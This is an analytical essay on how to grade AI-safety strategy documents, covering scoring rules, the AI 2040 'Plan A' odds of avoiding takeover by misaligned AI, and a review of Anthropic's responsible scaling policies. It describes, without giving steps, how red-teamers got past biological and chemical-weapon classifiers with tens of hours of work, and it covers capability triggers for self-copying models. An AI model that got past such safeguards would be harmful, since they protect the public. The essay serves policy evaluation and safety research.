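The first of these tests is feasible now. The third is harder than it looks because AI companies copy each other's methods, so almost every leading model has benefited from RLHF. It is also hard to distinguish progress in safety from progress in general capabilities. One group of researchers found that about half the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with general capabilities, so a better score on those may only mean that the model is more capable.

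### Choosing the comparison world

People who disagree with Ngo often compare the present with a different alternative than he does. One reader thought "pessimise" should mean leaving something worse off than if the field had never existed, and doubted that this was true of alignment. Another compared the present with a world in which the same people had done only safety research, and alignment might well be further ahead at today's level of capability. The first reader replied that falling short of that standard is not the same as doing harm. Animal welfare would also be better off if effective altruists had worked on nothing else, but nobody would say that those who chose AI had made it worse.

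In 1996 Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published criteria for judging claims about what might have happened. Three are especially useful here.

**A good comparison is a world that differs from ours as little as possible.** A world without any concern about AI risk is a poor comparison, because it might not contain DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Shane Legg was giving talks about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind. It would be easier to reason about a world in which Irving stayed at OpenAI, or the WebGPT team worked on something else.

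A counterfactual should be consistent with known facts. If alignment researchers had not worked on RLHF, Google would still have had LaMDA, and computing power would still have become cheaper. One reader argued from trends like these that the field sped up AI by 24 to 48 months at most. He gave no calculation, so the range is a rough personal estimate, but even two years would be a large effect.

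A claim that a playbook made a difference should state the mechanism. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly once they saw what it could do. This mechanism implies that something else, such as a shortage of chips, would limit progress after an early start. Ngo objects that safety-minded people found reasons to speed up one input after another, always assuming that some other bottleneck would remain. A defender of the overhang argument replied that starting earlier still means less computing power at each stage, so progress at that stage is slower. To test this, both sides would have to say in advance which input was the bottleneck and how it should have grown.

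How much credit or blame a team gets also depends on how large a change the grader imagines. If three teams are all close to building the same product, removing any one might delay it by three months, while removing all three might delay it by 30. Each team can then truthfully say that it made little difference, even though together they made a large one. Ngo thinks this happened with chatbots, because the rivals who would supposedly have built them anyway also employed alignment researchers. A grader should therefore estimate the effect of the whole group as well as that of each member.

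The same standard has to apply to benefits. A commenter complained that people who speed up AI for the sake of safety take credit for the benefits but assume the harm would have happened anyway. If a rival would soon have developed RLHF, it might also soon have developed the safety techniques that came from it.

Harm avoided by keeping quiet is even harder to measure. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies complex systems and AI, recalled that in early 2023 its members discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. They decided not to publish, and he says people get almost no credit for such decisions. One reader suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each withheld idea, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets its author prove later that the text existed when the hash was published.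 Another reader thought that writing an idea up well enough to count would take too much work. Even a perfect record would prove only that the group had the idea and kept it private. To claim that its silence slowed anyone down, the group would also have to show that nobody else was about to publish the same thing.

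## Can one score cover a whole strategy document?

A government choosing between two playbooks wants to know which one gave better advice, and forty separate marks for forecasts, rules and warnings are of little use for that. To compare the playbooks, a grader has to put a value on advice. This fits the mathematics of scoring, which is mostly about decisions.

### Every score belongs to a decision

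As described earlier, Dawid and Musio turned decision problems into proper scoring rules by scoring a forecast by the result of acting on it. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that any proper score can also be turned into a decision problem. The possible actions are to announce different probabilities, and the payoff is the score. Because the score is proper, the best action is to announce the true probability, so a forecast's score is the payoff from acting on it.

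The Brier score corresponds to a fairly ordinary set of decisions. Suppose a disaster would cost 1 and a safeguard against it costs c. Someone who trusts a forecast of p buys every safeguard that costs less than p. If the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average regret, meaning the loss compared with perfect foresight, is

p²/2 if the disaster does not happen
(1 − p)²/2 if it does

This is half the Brier score, so grading with the Brier score gives equal weight to a safeguard that costs half the possible loss and one that costs a hundredth of it. Safety advice is often about cheap precautions against huge losses, where small probabilities matter most. If a safeguard costs 5% of the loss, forecasts of 10% and 40% both justify it, but a forecast of 3% does not and leaves people unprotected.

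Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 40% on days when the chance of rain is 20%, and 60% on days when it is 80%. The forecasts are off by 20 percentage points every day, yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% would make the same choices if they knew the true chances. Someone who takes one whenever the chance is above 30% would carry it on all the drier days, when the true chance is below their threshold. So anyone scoring a whole playbook has to specify whose decision the score is about.

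### Scoring advice that nobody took

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, applies the same idea to recommendations. His *decision-value score* is

score = v(a, y)

where a is the action the adviser recommended, y is the state of the world that occurred, and v is the value of that action in that state. The action people actually took does not appear in the formula. Here are the scores for advice on an insurance policy that costs 5 and covers a 10% chance of losing 100.

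| Advice | Loss occurs (10%) | No loss (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the policy | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Don't buy it | −100 | 0 | −10 |

If a storm destroys the house, the adviser who said to buy insurance scores −5 even if the owner ignored the advice, because the grader knows what the policy would have paid. Advisers maximize their expected score by recommending the action they think is best, but they have no reason to get the probability of a storm right.

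The method assumes that the advice doesn't change the chance of each state. That is true of storms, but suppose the danger is an electrical fire and the adviser recommends rewiring the house. If the owner follows the advice and no fire breaks out, the score records only the cost of the work. The grader could instead use whether the old wiring was faulty as the state, since the advice can't affect that. But the value of rewiring then depends on how often such faults start fires, which the grader has to estimate.

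Playbooks usually break the assumption because their authors want to change what companies and governments do. The assumption fails whenever a decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only what happens next. This also allows the false reports about untaken actions described earlier. Facts such as how hard it is to align a superhuman AI work better as states for a playbook than events such as an arms race, because the advice might cause or prevent those events.

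### Right on average, wrong nine times in ten

Like the safeguard described earlier, the policy is worth buying on average but leaves the buyer worse off nine times out of ten. An adviser who always said "don't buy" would look right 90% of the time but cost clients twice as much on average as buying the policy would.

Realised values eventually show which advice was better. Compared with not buying, buying the policy gains 95 in one case out of ten and loses 5 in the other nine, for an average gain of 5 and a standard deviation of 30. The average gain is twice its standard error only after 144 independent cases. With ten cases, there is a 35% chance that no insured loss occurs and every policy looks like a waste of money.

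A grader can judge expected value from a single case, but has to justify the 10% estimate. Publishing the break-even chance, 5% here, helps because readers who doubt the 10% then only have to decide whether the true chance was above 5%.

### Plan A and its rivals

The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) "a recommendation, not a prediction", which makes it a good test case. In this successor to *AI 2027*, the US and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

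Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, sets out its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would gain time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train frontier models. Other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up. Progress would be reversible, because each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed.

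The authors compared Plan A with several alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates by one of the authors, Eli Lifland, that assume the US attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' odds that each plan will happen.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a "great future" | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
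| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Few other playbooks give probabilities both with and without the recommended action. Even if the figures are right, the final outcome would be a poor guide to who gave good advice, because Plan A would still end in an AI takeover 28% of the time, and the race would avoid one 25% of the time.

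Plan A's score depends heavily on what the grader compares it with. It gains 47 percentage points over the race, but only 27 over domestic regulation and 22 over sabotage. Lifland's table has no figures for Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, so Plan A's gain over it could be negative. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested a "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms keep improving. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans competitive with the published one.

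Comparing a playbook with doing nothing shows whether people should have acted, but it makes almost any sensible advice look good. Comparing it with the consensus of the time better shows what the playbook added. For someone who had to choose a plan, the fairest comparison is with the best rival they could have read then. The grader should choose the rivals by a rule to avoid picking them with hindsight. Plan A can also serve as a baseline for other plans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, describes it as a floor. When a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it would lead to an equally good outcome.

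The best plan may also not be the best one to advocate. Suppose that publishing Plan A makes it 1 percentage point more likely and the race 1 point less likely. On Lifland's figures, this raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.01 × 47 = 0.47 points. If the same effort made domestic regulation 5 points more likely, the gain would be 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. Kokotajlo says the team considered only recommendations it could imagine governments adopting, and chose the best of these rather than the most likely. He now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then approaching China, which he considers more plausible and a better strategy.

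### Why the parts don't add up

Scoring a whole document by marking each recommendation and adding up the marks gives the wrong total when recommendations overlap. Suppose two safeguards would each halve a 10% risk, so each is worth 5 percentage points alone. Together they remove 7.5 points if they work independently, but only 5 if they prevent the same accidents. Adding the separate marks gives 10 points in both cases, as if the risk had disappeared. A fairer method is to average what each safeguard adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Each then gets 3.75 points if they are independent and 2.5 if they are duplicates.

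Plan A's principles overlap in this way. Kokotajlo says slowing down and publishing research would naturally let others catch up, so the principle of spreading AI widely deserves little credit of its own. Reversibility, by contrast, fixes a problem the other principles create. If the deal broke down after years of chip production, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. A government that adopted every principle except reversibility would score 75% on a checklist, but might be in more danger than that score suggests.

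The authors' tabletop exercises suggest another dependence between parts of the plan. They ran about ten games in which the US and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. In one, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something similar happening about twice. This gives a reason to think that the limits are worth much less without transparency, though a game can't show what would really happen. The grader should therefore ask how much worse the whole plan would be without each part.

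A prediction's weight should depend on how much the advice would change if the prediction were wrong. In Plan A's scenario, the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and adults receive a dividend that reaches about $1 million a year by 2035. According to Hamamoto, the economics drew more criticism than anything else in Plan A. But *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that the plan would hold up even if the economic effects were much smaller. If so, a failed growth forecast should count very little against Plan A. The forecast that inspectors can find nearly all the world's AI chips deserves far more weight, because the deal depends on it.

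### Whose values set the payoff?

Lifland's two measures of success rank some of the plans differently. Sabotaging China scores five points higher than domestic regulation on avoiding takeover, but the two tie on the chance of a great future. Anyone who also counts the risk of war, which the authors think is high under sabotage, would probably prefer regulation.

Delay also has drawbacks. Plan A postpones superintelligence by ten years and raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 points compared with the race. On these figures, someone who prefers the race must think each year of delay is at least as bad as losing 4.7 points of that chance. At the other extreme, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if AI research continues in anything like its present form. The commenter wants a ban on new models and thinks the less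 computing power in the world, the better, so the growth that Plan A's supporters count as a benefit would be a danger on this view.

Hu and Wu face a similar problem, because a forecaster doesn't know what decisions people will make with a forecast. They measure the worst loss that poor calibration could cause across every possible set of payoffs on a fixed scale. A playbook can't be tested that thoroughly, but a grader can score it under several sets of values and publish the range. If the advice beats its baseline under all of them, readers don't need to agree on which values are right.

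### One number or a profile?

A playbook might contain accurate forecasts and sensible advice that turned out badly, and have no influence on anyone. If each of these were marked separately, the average would not describe any of them. It would also depend on how much weight each mark got. Suppose one playbook gets 90 for its forecasts and 40 for its advice, while another gets 60 for both. The first has the higher average, 65 to 60, if the two marks count equally, but the lower one, about 57 to 60, if advice counts double.

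There is still a good case for a single score. A funder with one grant to give has to rank the applicants somehow, and a grader who gives a single score has to state the trade-offs that readers would otherwise make without noticing. If a document gets six separate marks, its authors can also advertise the best one and omit the rest.

A profile is the better public record because readers can apply their own weights. A single number makes sense for a question about a particular decision, such as how much Plan A would have raised the chance of avoiding takeover, compared with racing, if the US had begun it in early 2029. Lifland's estimate is 47 points. The grader might reach a different figure but would be estimating the same thing.

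### What scoring does to authors

Authors who expect to be graded will write to score well. If graders count successes, the insurance adviser scores best by saying "don't buy". If they count how much of the advice companies adopt, authors score best by recommending what companies already plan to do. Vague advice is the safest. Plan A faced ridicule for giving a specific growth figure, and could have avoided it by promising "large economic benefits".

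If graders gave extra marks for specific claims, authors would soon learn to add dates and precise figures to predictions that everyone already expects to come true. Extra detail can also make a scenario more vivid but less likely. If ten details each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

It is better to reward authors for beating the Brier score of the consensus forecast:

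improvement = (consensus forecast − outcome)² − (author's forecast − outcome)²

Suppose the consensus is 30% and the author says 60%. The author gains 0.33 if the event happens and loses 0.27 if it doesn't. Repeating the consensus scores zero either way. The score is still proper as long as the author can't influence the consensus figure, so the grader should record that figure before the playbook comes out. Authors could still hunt for questions that nobody else has thought about, so the grader needs to choose the questions, or their weights, by how much each question matters to the advice.

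The choice of grader also affects authors' incentives. Della Penna mainly wants advisers to influence the decision without being able to "write the answer key" for their own work. He shows that a grader's known bias is enough to reward dishonesty. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, but the grader will mark it true 60% of the time. An author who gets a point for matching the verdict expects 0.6 points for saying "true" and 0.4 for saying "false". Larger rewards don't help, because doubling the reward also doubles the gain from pandering.

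Random checks help. If an independent grader replaces the biased one half the time, the expected gain from pandering to the biased one halves. This only works if authors can't predict or influence which claims get the independent check. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* itself, which is much better than no grading. Having outsiders grade a random sample of the claims could make the next round more convincing.

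### What a future grader of Plan A would need

Plan A contains more gradable material than most playbooks. Kokotajlo says everything in it is a prediction except the key recommendations, and a supplement on the plan's assumptions covers the distinction in more detail. Some parts mix the two. He says the citizens' dividend and some foreign aid are recommendations, but the low share that goes to foreigners is a prediction, and the authors would prefer a higher one. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the advice, notes that Plan A's authors seem careful not to call the final handover of control to AI wise.

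The scenario also includes dates and thresholds. By the end of the deal's first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. In a reply quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. A grader can test such claims only if something like the deal happens. The authors' odds imply an 85% to 97% chance that it won't, in which case most of the predictions about its effects will be void.

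Predictions about the years before the 2029 deal don't have this problem. In the scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027, and AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election. By then, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. Graders can check these predictions whichever plan the government chooses. The estimate that racing has a 25% chance of avoiding takeover is much harder to check, because if AI takes over, there will probably be nobody left to grade the estimate.

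Graders will also need to specify which version they are scoring. In Alexander's launch post, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033, while in the text that Hamamoto read in October, it starts at $45,000 in 2032. The odds vary too, and 80,000 Hours' 5–20% chance is for Plan A "or something like it", a broader event than the one in Lifland's table.

The authors could make Plan A much easier to grade with a page of additions. The thresholds in the last column are invented examples.

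| Item | What the authors already provide | What they could add |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deal in 2029 | Begin talks when AI does half the research at any leading company, or by mid-2028 if that comes first |
| Odds with and without the action | Estimates for Plans A to D as a whole | Odds for Plan S and for transparency alone, with a date by which to judge each outcome |
| Signs of failure | The two likeliest failures: regulators approve a dangerous AI, or the deal breaks down | Halt development if inspectors can't find 2% of chips after a year, or if regulators miss one in ten deliberately planted flaws |
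| Reasons to switch plans | Prefer Plan S if deals can last for decades; go faster if a long slowdown would require blind trust in China | The evidence that would settle each point, and who would judge it |
| Review date | A log of corrections | Outside graders review the July 2026 text in July 2028 and July 2030 |

The trigger matters most. The deal in the scenario doesn't begin until 2029, but Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, a government that followed the calendar would start too late. A reader on Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan should adapt if progress is slower than expected, which is also a gap. A trigger based on what AI can do would deal with both cases, and by the first review graders could say whether it had occurred and whether anyone had acted on it.

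## What does a full grading look like? Responsible scaling policies from 2023 to 2026

Plan A is too new to grade, but responsible scaling policies (RSPs) have dated texts that can be compared with more than two years of company conduct. An RSP makes a company's further work on AI conditional on safeguards that get stronger as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea.

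### What METR and Anthropic wrote in 2023

METR gave three examples of what a company might promise. It called the first two illustrative, so a grader shouldn't treat their details as any company's commitment.

| Trigger | Required safeguards | If the developer can't provide them |
|---|---|---|
| A model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon | Users can't get this help, and nobody malicious can steal the model | Don't deploy it, even internally; build no more such models until security is good enough |
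| A model can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles | Very strong information security, and later perhaps assurance that the model is aligned | Keep it in extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both |
| A model could cause human extinction or automate AI research | Possibly major advances in safety science | Perhaps pause indefinitely |

METR also listed five parts of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under "response", METR asked whether the developer was prepared to "pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved".

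There was an escape clause. METR wrote that if developers thought their rivals were creating unacceptable risks, and had tried everything else, including "advocating intensively for regulatory action", then "in some scenarios they may continue scaling ...". They would have to tell their employees, their boards and the authorities that they were using the clause and that "their scaling is no longer safe".

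METR softened its claims within a month. The September text, which survives in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward for reducing risks of major catastrophes". After readers objected, METR wrote instead that good policies would significantly reduce the risk compared with "business as usual", and added that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The October version is much easier to defend in 2026, but METR made the change before anyone had seen any results.

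Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or if it showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model that showed any "meaningful catastrophic misuse risk under adversarial testing by world-class red-teamers", as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* puts it. Anthropic compared the scheme to "building the airplane while flying it" and had not yet written the rules for ASL-4.

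Anthropic was less tentative about stopping. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The commitment would apply whenever the company's ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety rules.

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. Autonomous replication had previously triggered stronger safeguards automatically, but it now became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance and required staff to argue that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. The revision tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research, but *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a complaint that the red lines had become harder to identify.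 The second version had its own escape clause. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, admit the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

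The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for a model that can automate AI research, which Anthropic defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong case that even a top-tier state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of alignment, and published reports with outside review.

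Two new kinds of document support this. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of current models and explain why Anthropic is going ahead despite them.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Both are if-then commitments, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions are met. Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by July, and used the first to clarify that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

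### Karnofsky's own review

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) came out on the same day as version 3.0 of the policy and reviews the old policy goal by goal. He is far from a neutral grader, since he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, led the work on the new version, and is married to the company's president. One commenter was astonished that people had written long replies without mentioning the financial conflict of interest. Karnofsky admits several things that embarrass Anthropic, which would normally make him more believable. But most of these admissions concern harm from the old rules, so they also support the change he wanted.

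His first goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He counts Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks as a partial success. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.)

Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on information security. It led Anthropic to work hard on limiting how fast data can leave its network, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a large model. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but that it may have drawn attention away from many small improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

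Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, and he says Anthropic would probably have met that easier standard without the limits on data. On LessWrong, a critic argued that Anthropic still fell short, because staff at companies that run its data centres, such as Amazon and Google, might be able to steal the models. The reply was that a May 2025 revision of the policy had excluded this threat. The revision took effect the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, so a grader who uses its wording is judging the company against a standard it had only just clarified.

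Karnofsky thinks preparation for the higher levels did harm. People understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. If staff had concluded that a model had those capabilities, the old policy would have required a pause that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were safe enough, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

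One reader replied that this pressure was a reason to doubt that Anthropic could govern itself, and that the company had responded by removing the consequences. Karnofsky answered that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not orders from executives. Either way, people with a lot to lose were deciding whether the trigger had occurred. An outside judge could have reduced that problem while keeping the pause.

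His second goal was to try out practices that governments could later require. The policies spread quickly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky says no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under defined conditions. A commenter pointed to the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. That is closer to a conditional pause than Karnofsky acknowledges, although the company makes the first judgement.

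The third goal was wider agreement about the risks, and he reports some success. Anthropic published a long explanation of its ASL-3 safeguards. He says staff who want to weaken a safeguard now often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

### The risk line that never appeared

Karnofsky also says he wrongly assumed that AI would cross a single "risk line" early enough that companies had not yet put the public in much danger, but late enough that a campaign for global action could succeed.

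As evidence, he cites Anthropic's experience after May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a lot of work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the gap between these two thresholds a "grey zone".

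A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose safeguards are worth their cost once the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 5%, but governments will act only when it exceeds 50%. A model starts at 5% and then sets off a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. The chance that it is dangerous is now

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

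Clearly, the company should add safeguards and the government will wait. A second positive result would raise the figure to 77% if the two tests were independent, but quick tests of the same knowledge tend to give wrong results in the same cases.

METR had partly foreseen this in 2023, when it warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms. In assumption-based planning terms, it had listed the assumption that such tests could be built as vulnerable. But its hedge, an escape clause, depended on the same assumption as the plan, because a developer using it had to announce "immediate (not future hypothetical) catastrophic risks" and would have no proof of any in the grey zone.

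One reader thought it was too early to call the assumption wrong, because models were only now becoming dangerous enough to worry about and Anthropic had never tried to persuade people with a public action that required a sacrifice. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that agreement is impossible. It doesn't support the idea that crossing a single line would serve as a warning, because Anthropic crossed the precautionary line in 2025 and few people outside the field were alarmed.

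As a precaution, however, the rule worked as intended. It didn't require proof that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic added the safeguards while that was still uncertain.

### Did the policy cause the jailbreak defences?

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models are harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses than they would be without something very much like the RSP. He credits Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and says researchers prioritized developing them largely because of pressure from the policy.

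Teams across the company had to cooperate to get the classifiers into products. Engineers had to make them cheap and reliable, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners who sell access to the models had to run the same checks. The executive responsible for the policy met regularly with these departments. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, some teams would have cared about this work and others wouldn't, and the defences would have been weak.

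The claim passes a hoop test, because the policy came out well before the classifiers. Karnofsky's testimony also supports it, though less than an outsider's would. A further clue is that the strongest defences cover a narrow set of uses, chiefly biological weapons, which is where the policy demanded them. A company worried mainly about customers or bad publicity would probably have spread its effort over more topics. If each of these last two clues is twice as likely when the policy mattered as when it didn't, and they are independent, a grader who starts at 50% should end at

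(2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 1) = 80%

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic's safety-minded staff would have built the same defences anyway and wrote their existing priorities into the policy. Planning documents from before September 2023 could test this. A comparison with an equally cautious company that had no such policy would be better, but such a company would be hard to find because so many leading developers have copied the idea.

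It is less clear how much the defences help. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours' work, a trivial delay for someone building a biological weapon. One of his examples turned out to involve sarin, a chemical weapon that Anthropic's strongest filters did not cover at the time. But the people who found that jailbreak said they later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic then fixed the flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute needed many months to develop a procedure that produced one universal jailbreak, a single prompt that works for many questions.

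These figures measure different things. A patient expert may need only a week to get some dangerous answers, but a novice can't just copy a working prompt from the internet. Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to notice the attacker, and a novice may not be able to tell whether the answers are correct. So the defences are probably useful against people with basic technical training, the group ASL-3 was concerned with, and much less useful against a skilled team. Karnofsky is unsure whether they were worth the effort.

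### Was pausing ever a goal?

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He thought a few developers might slow down somewhat if they were far ahead, but none of his three goals depended on it.

METR's 2023 post gives a different impression. METR wrote that if the tests were accurate enough, people should "expect to halt AI development in cases where we do see dangerous capabilities". In April 2026, another person who helped write the post quoted this sentence as the vision behind RSPs.

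The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company may work hard to avoid a pause even if the people who proposed the rule never expected one. One commenter suggested that Karnofsky wanted the policy to threaten a pause because the threat would get safeguards built. His 2023 writing on RSPs also stressed regulation, which he hoped would follow from a consensus between people who disagreed about the size of the risk. METR's escape clause shows that METR did not want cautious developers to stop regardless of what others did. Karnofsky's account of his own hopes is therefore believable, but the rule METR recommended included halting, so a grader should assess that rule as well as what he hoped for.

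For Anthropic, the more important question is what it promised. In 2023 its researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only been explaining the policy's text and had not claimed that it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, rewrites its privacy policy and then shares them.

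Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the stronger impression. The fairest reading is probably that Anthropic promised to pause unless it first changed the policy openly and for good reasons. On that reading, it withdrew the promise in February 2026 rather than breaking it, since by its own account no pause was due. The withdrawal still matters to anyone who chose a job or a political strategy because of the promise.

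METR had asked developers not to change their policies "in a rushed or opaque way". The change was certainly not rushed, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025. It was somewhat opaque, because the public learned of the new policy only on the day it took effect, though Anthropic's staff could read drafts for months and some outsiders saw previews.

### Design, politics or will?

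Karnofsky mostly blames the design. METR and Anthropic had worked out what would make the risk low and set that as the target, without asking whether a company could reach it. He had assumed that companies would object to anything impossible and could easily revise the policy if they turned out to be wrong. He now thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable, like a runner's goal of a personal best instead of a world record.

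Habryka agrees that the security targets were impossible, but says this was obvious from the start. He recalls telling Anthropic employees that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers while continuing to develop AI at full speed, and says almost all of them dismissed him. Karnofsky also writes that he had thought this target unachievable if transformative AI came very soon, which makes missing it a foreseeable failure. He says he went along with it in the hope that people would "figure something out".

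The second explanation is politics. Karnofsky notes that RSPs appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were about as good as they ever were, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order on AI. The growing consensus he had hoped for didn't come. The planners were unlucky, but METR's first post had discussed the danger that incautious developers would rush ahead, so a bad political climate was one of the cases the policy was meant to handle.

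A reader objected that companies can influence political will, and that there might have been more of it if Anthropic's chief executive had told the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Habryka thinks the whole field made the mistake of taking political will as given. It put most of its people and money into conditional commitments when, in his view, it should have campaigned for laws that slow AI development directly, such as by making companies liable for harm. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less interest in such laws. The laws that have passed support his view, since they mostly require companies to publish frameworks of the kind RSPs made familiar. But they don't show what a well-funded campaign for stricter laws would have achieved, because nobody ran one on the scale of the work on conditional commitments.

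The third explanation is that Anthropic was never willing to make the sacrifices its policy required. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but thought it should still face consequences for having broken them. He argued that people's anger was the only thing that had enforced the old policy, and that Karnofsky was treating that anger as another reason to get rid of it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". Karnofsky had argued that governments find it easier to require what companies already do, but Mowshowitz countered that a company that stops making firm promises therefore leaves governments less to require.

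That goes a little too far, because the two promises to delay are specific enough for Anthropic to break. But after February 2026, outsiders have good reason to expect that Anthropic would revise them first. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost.

Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and said he had never had any faith in the policy. He asked people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and to ignore promises that nobody has yet had to keep. That rule is sensible, but it has to count successes too. Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards, at some cost, so by his own test the policy was not entirely empty.

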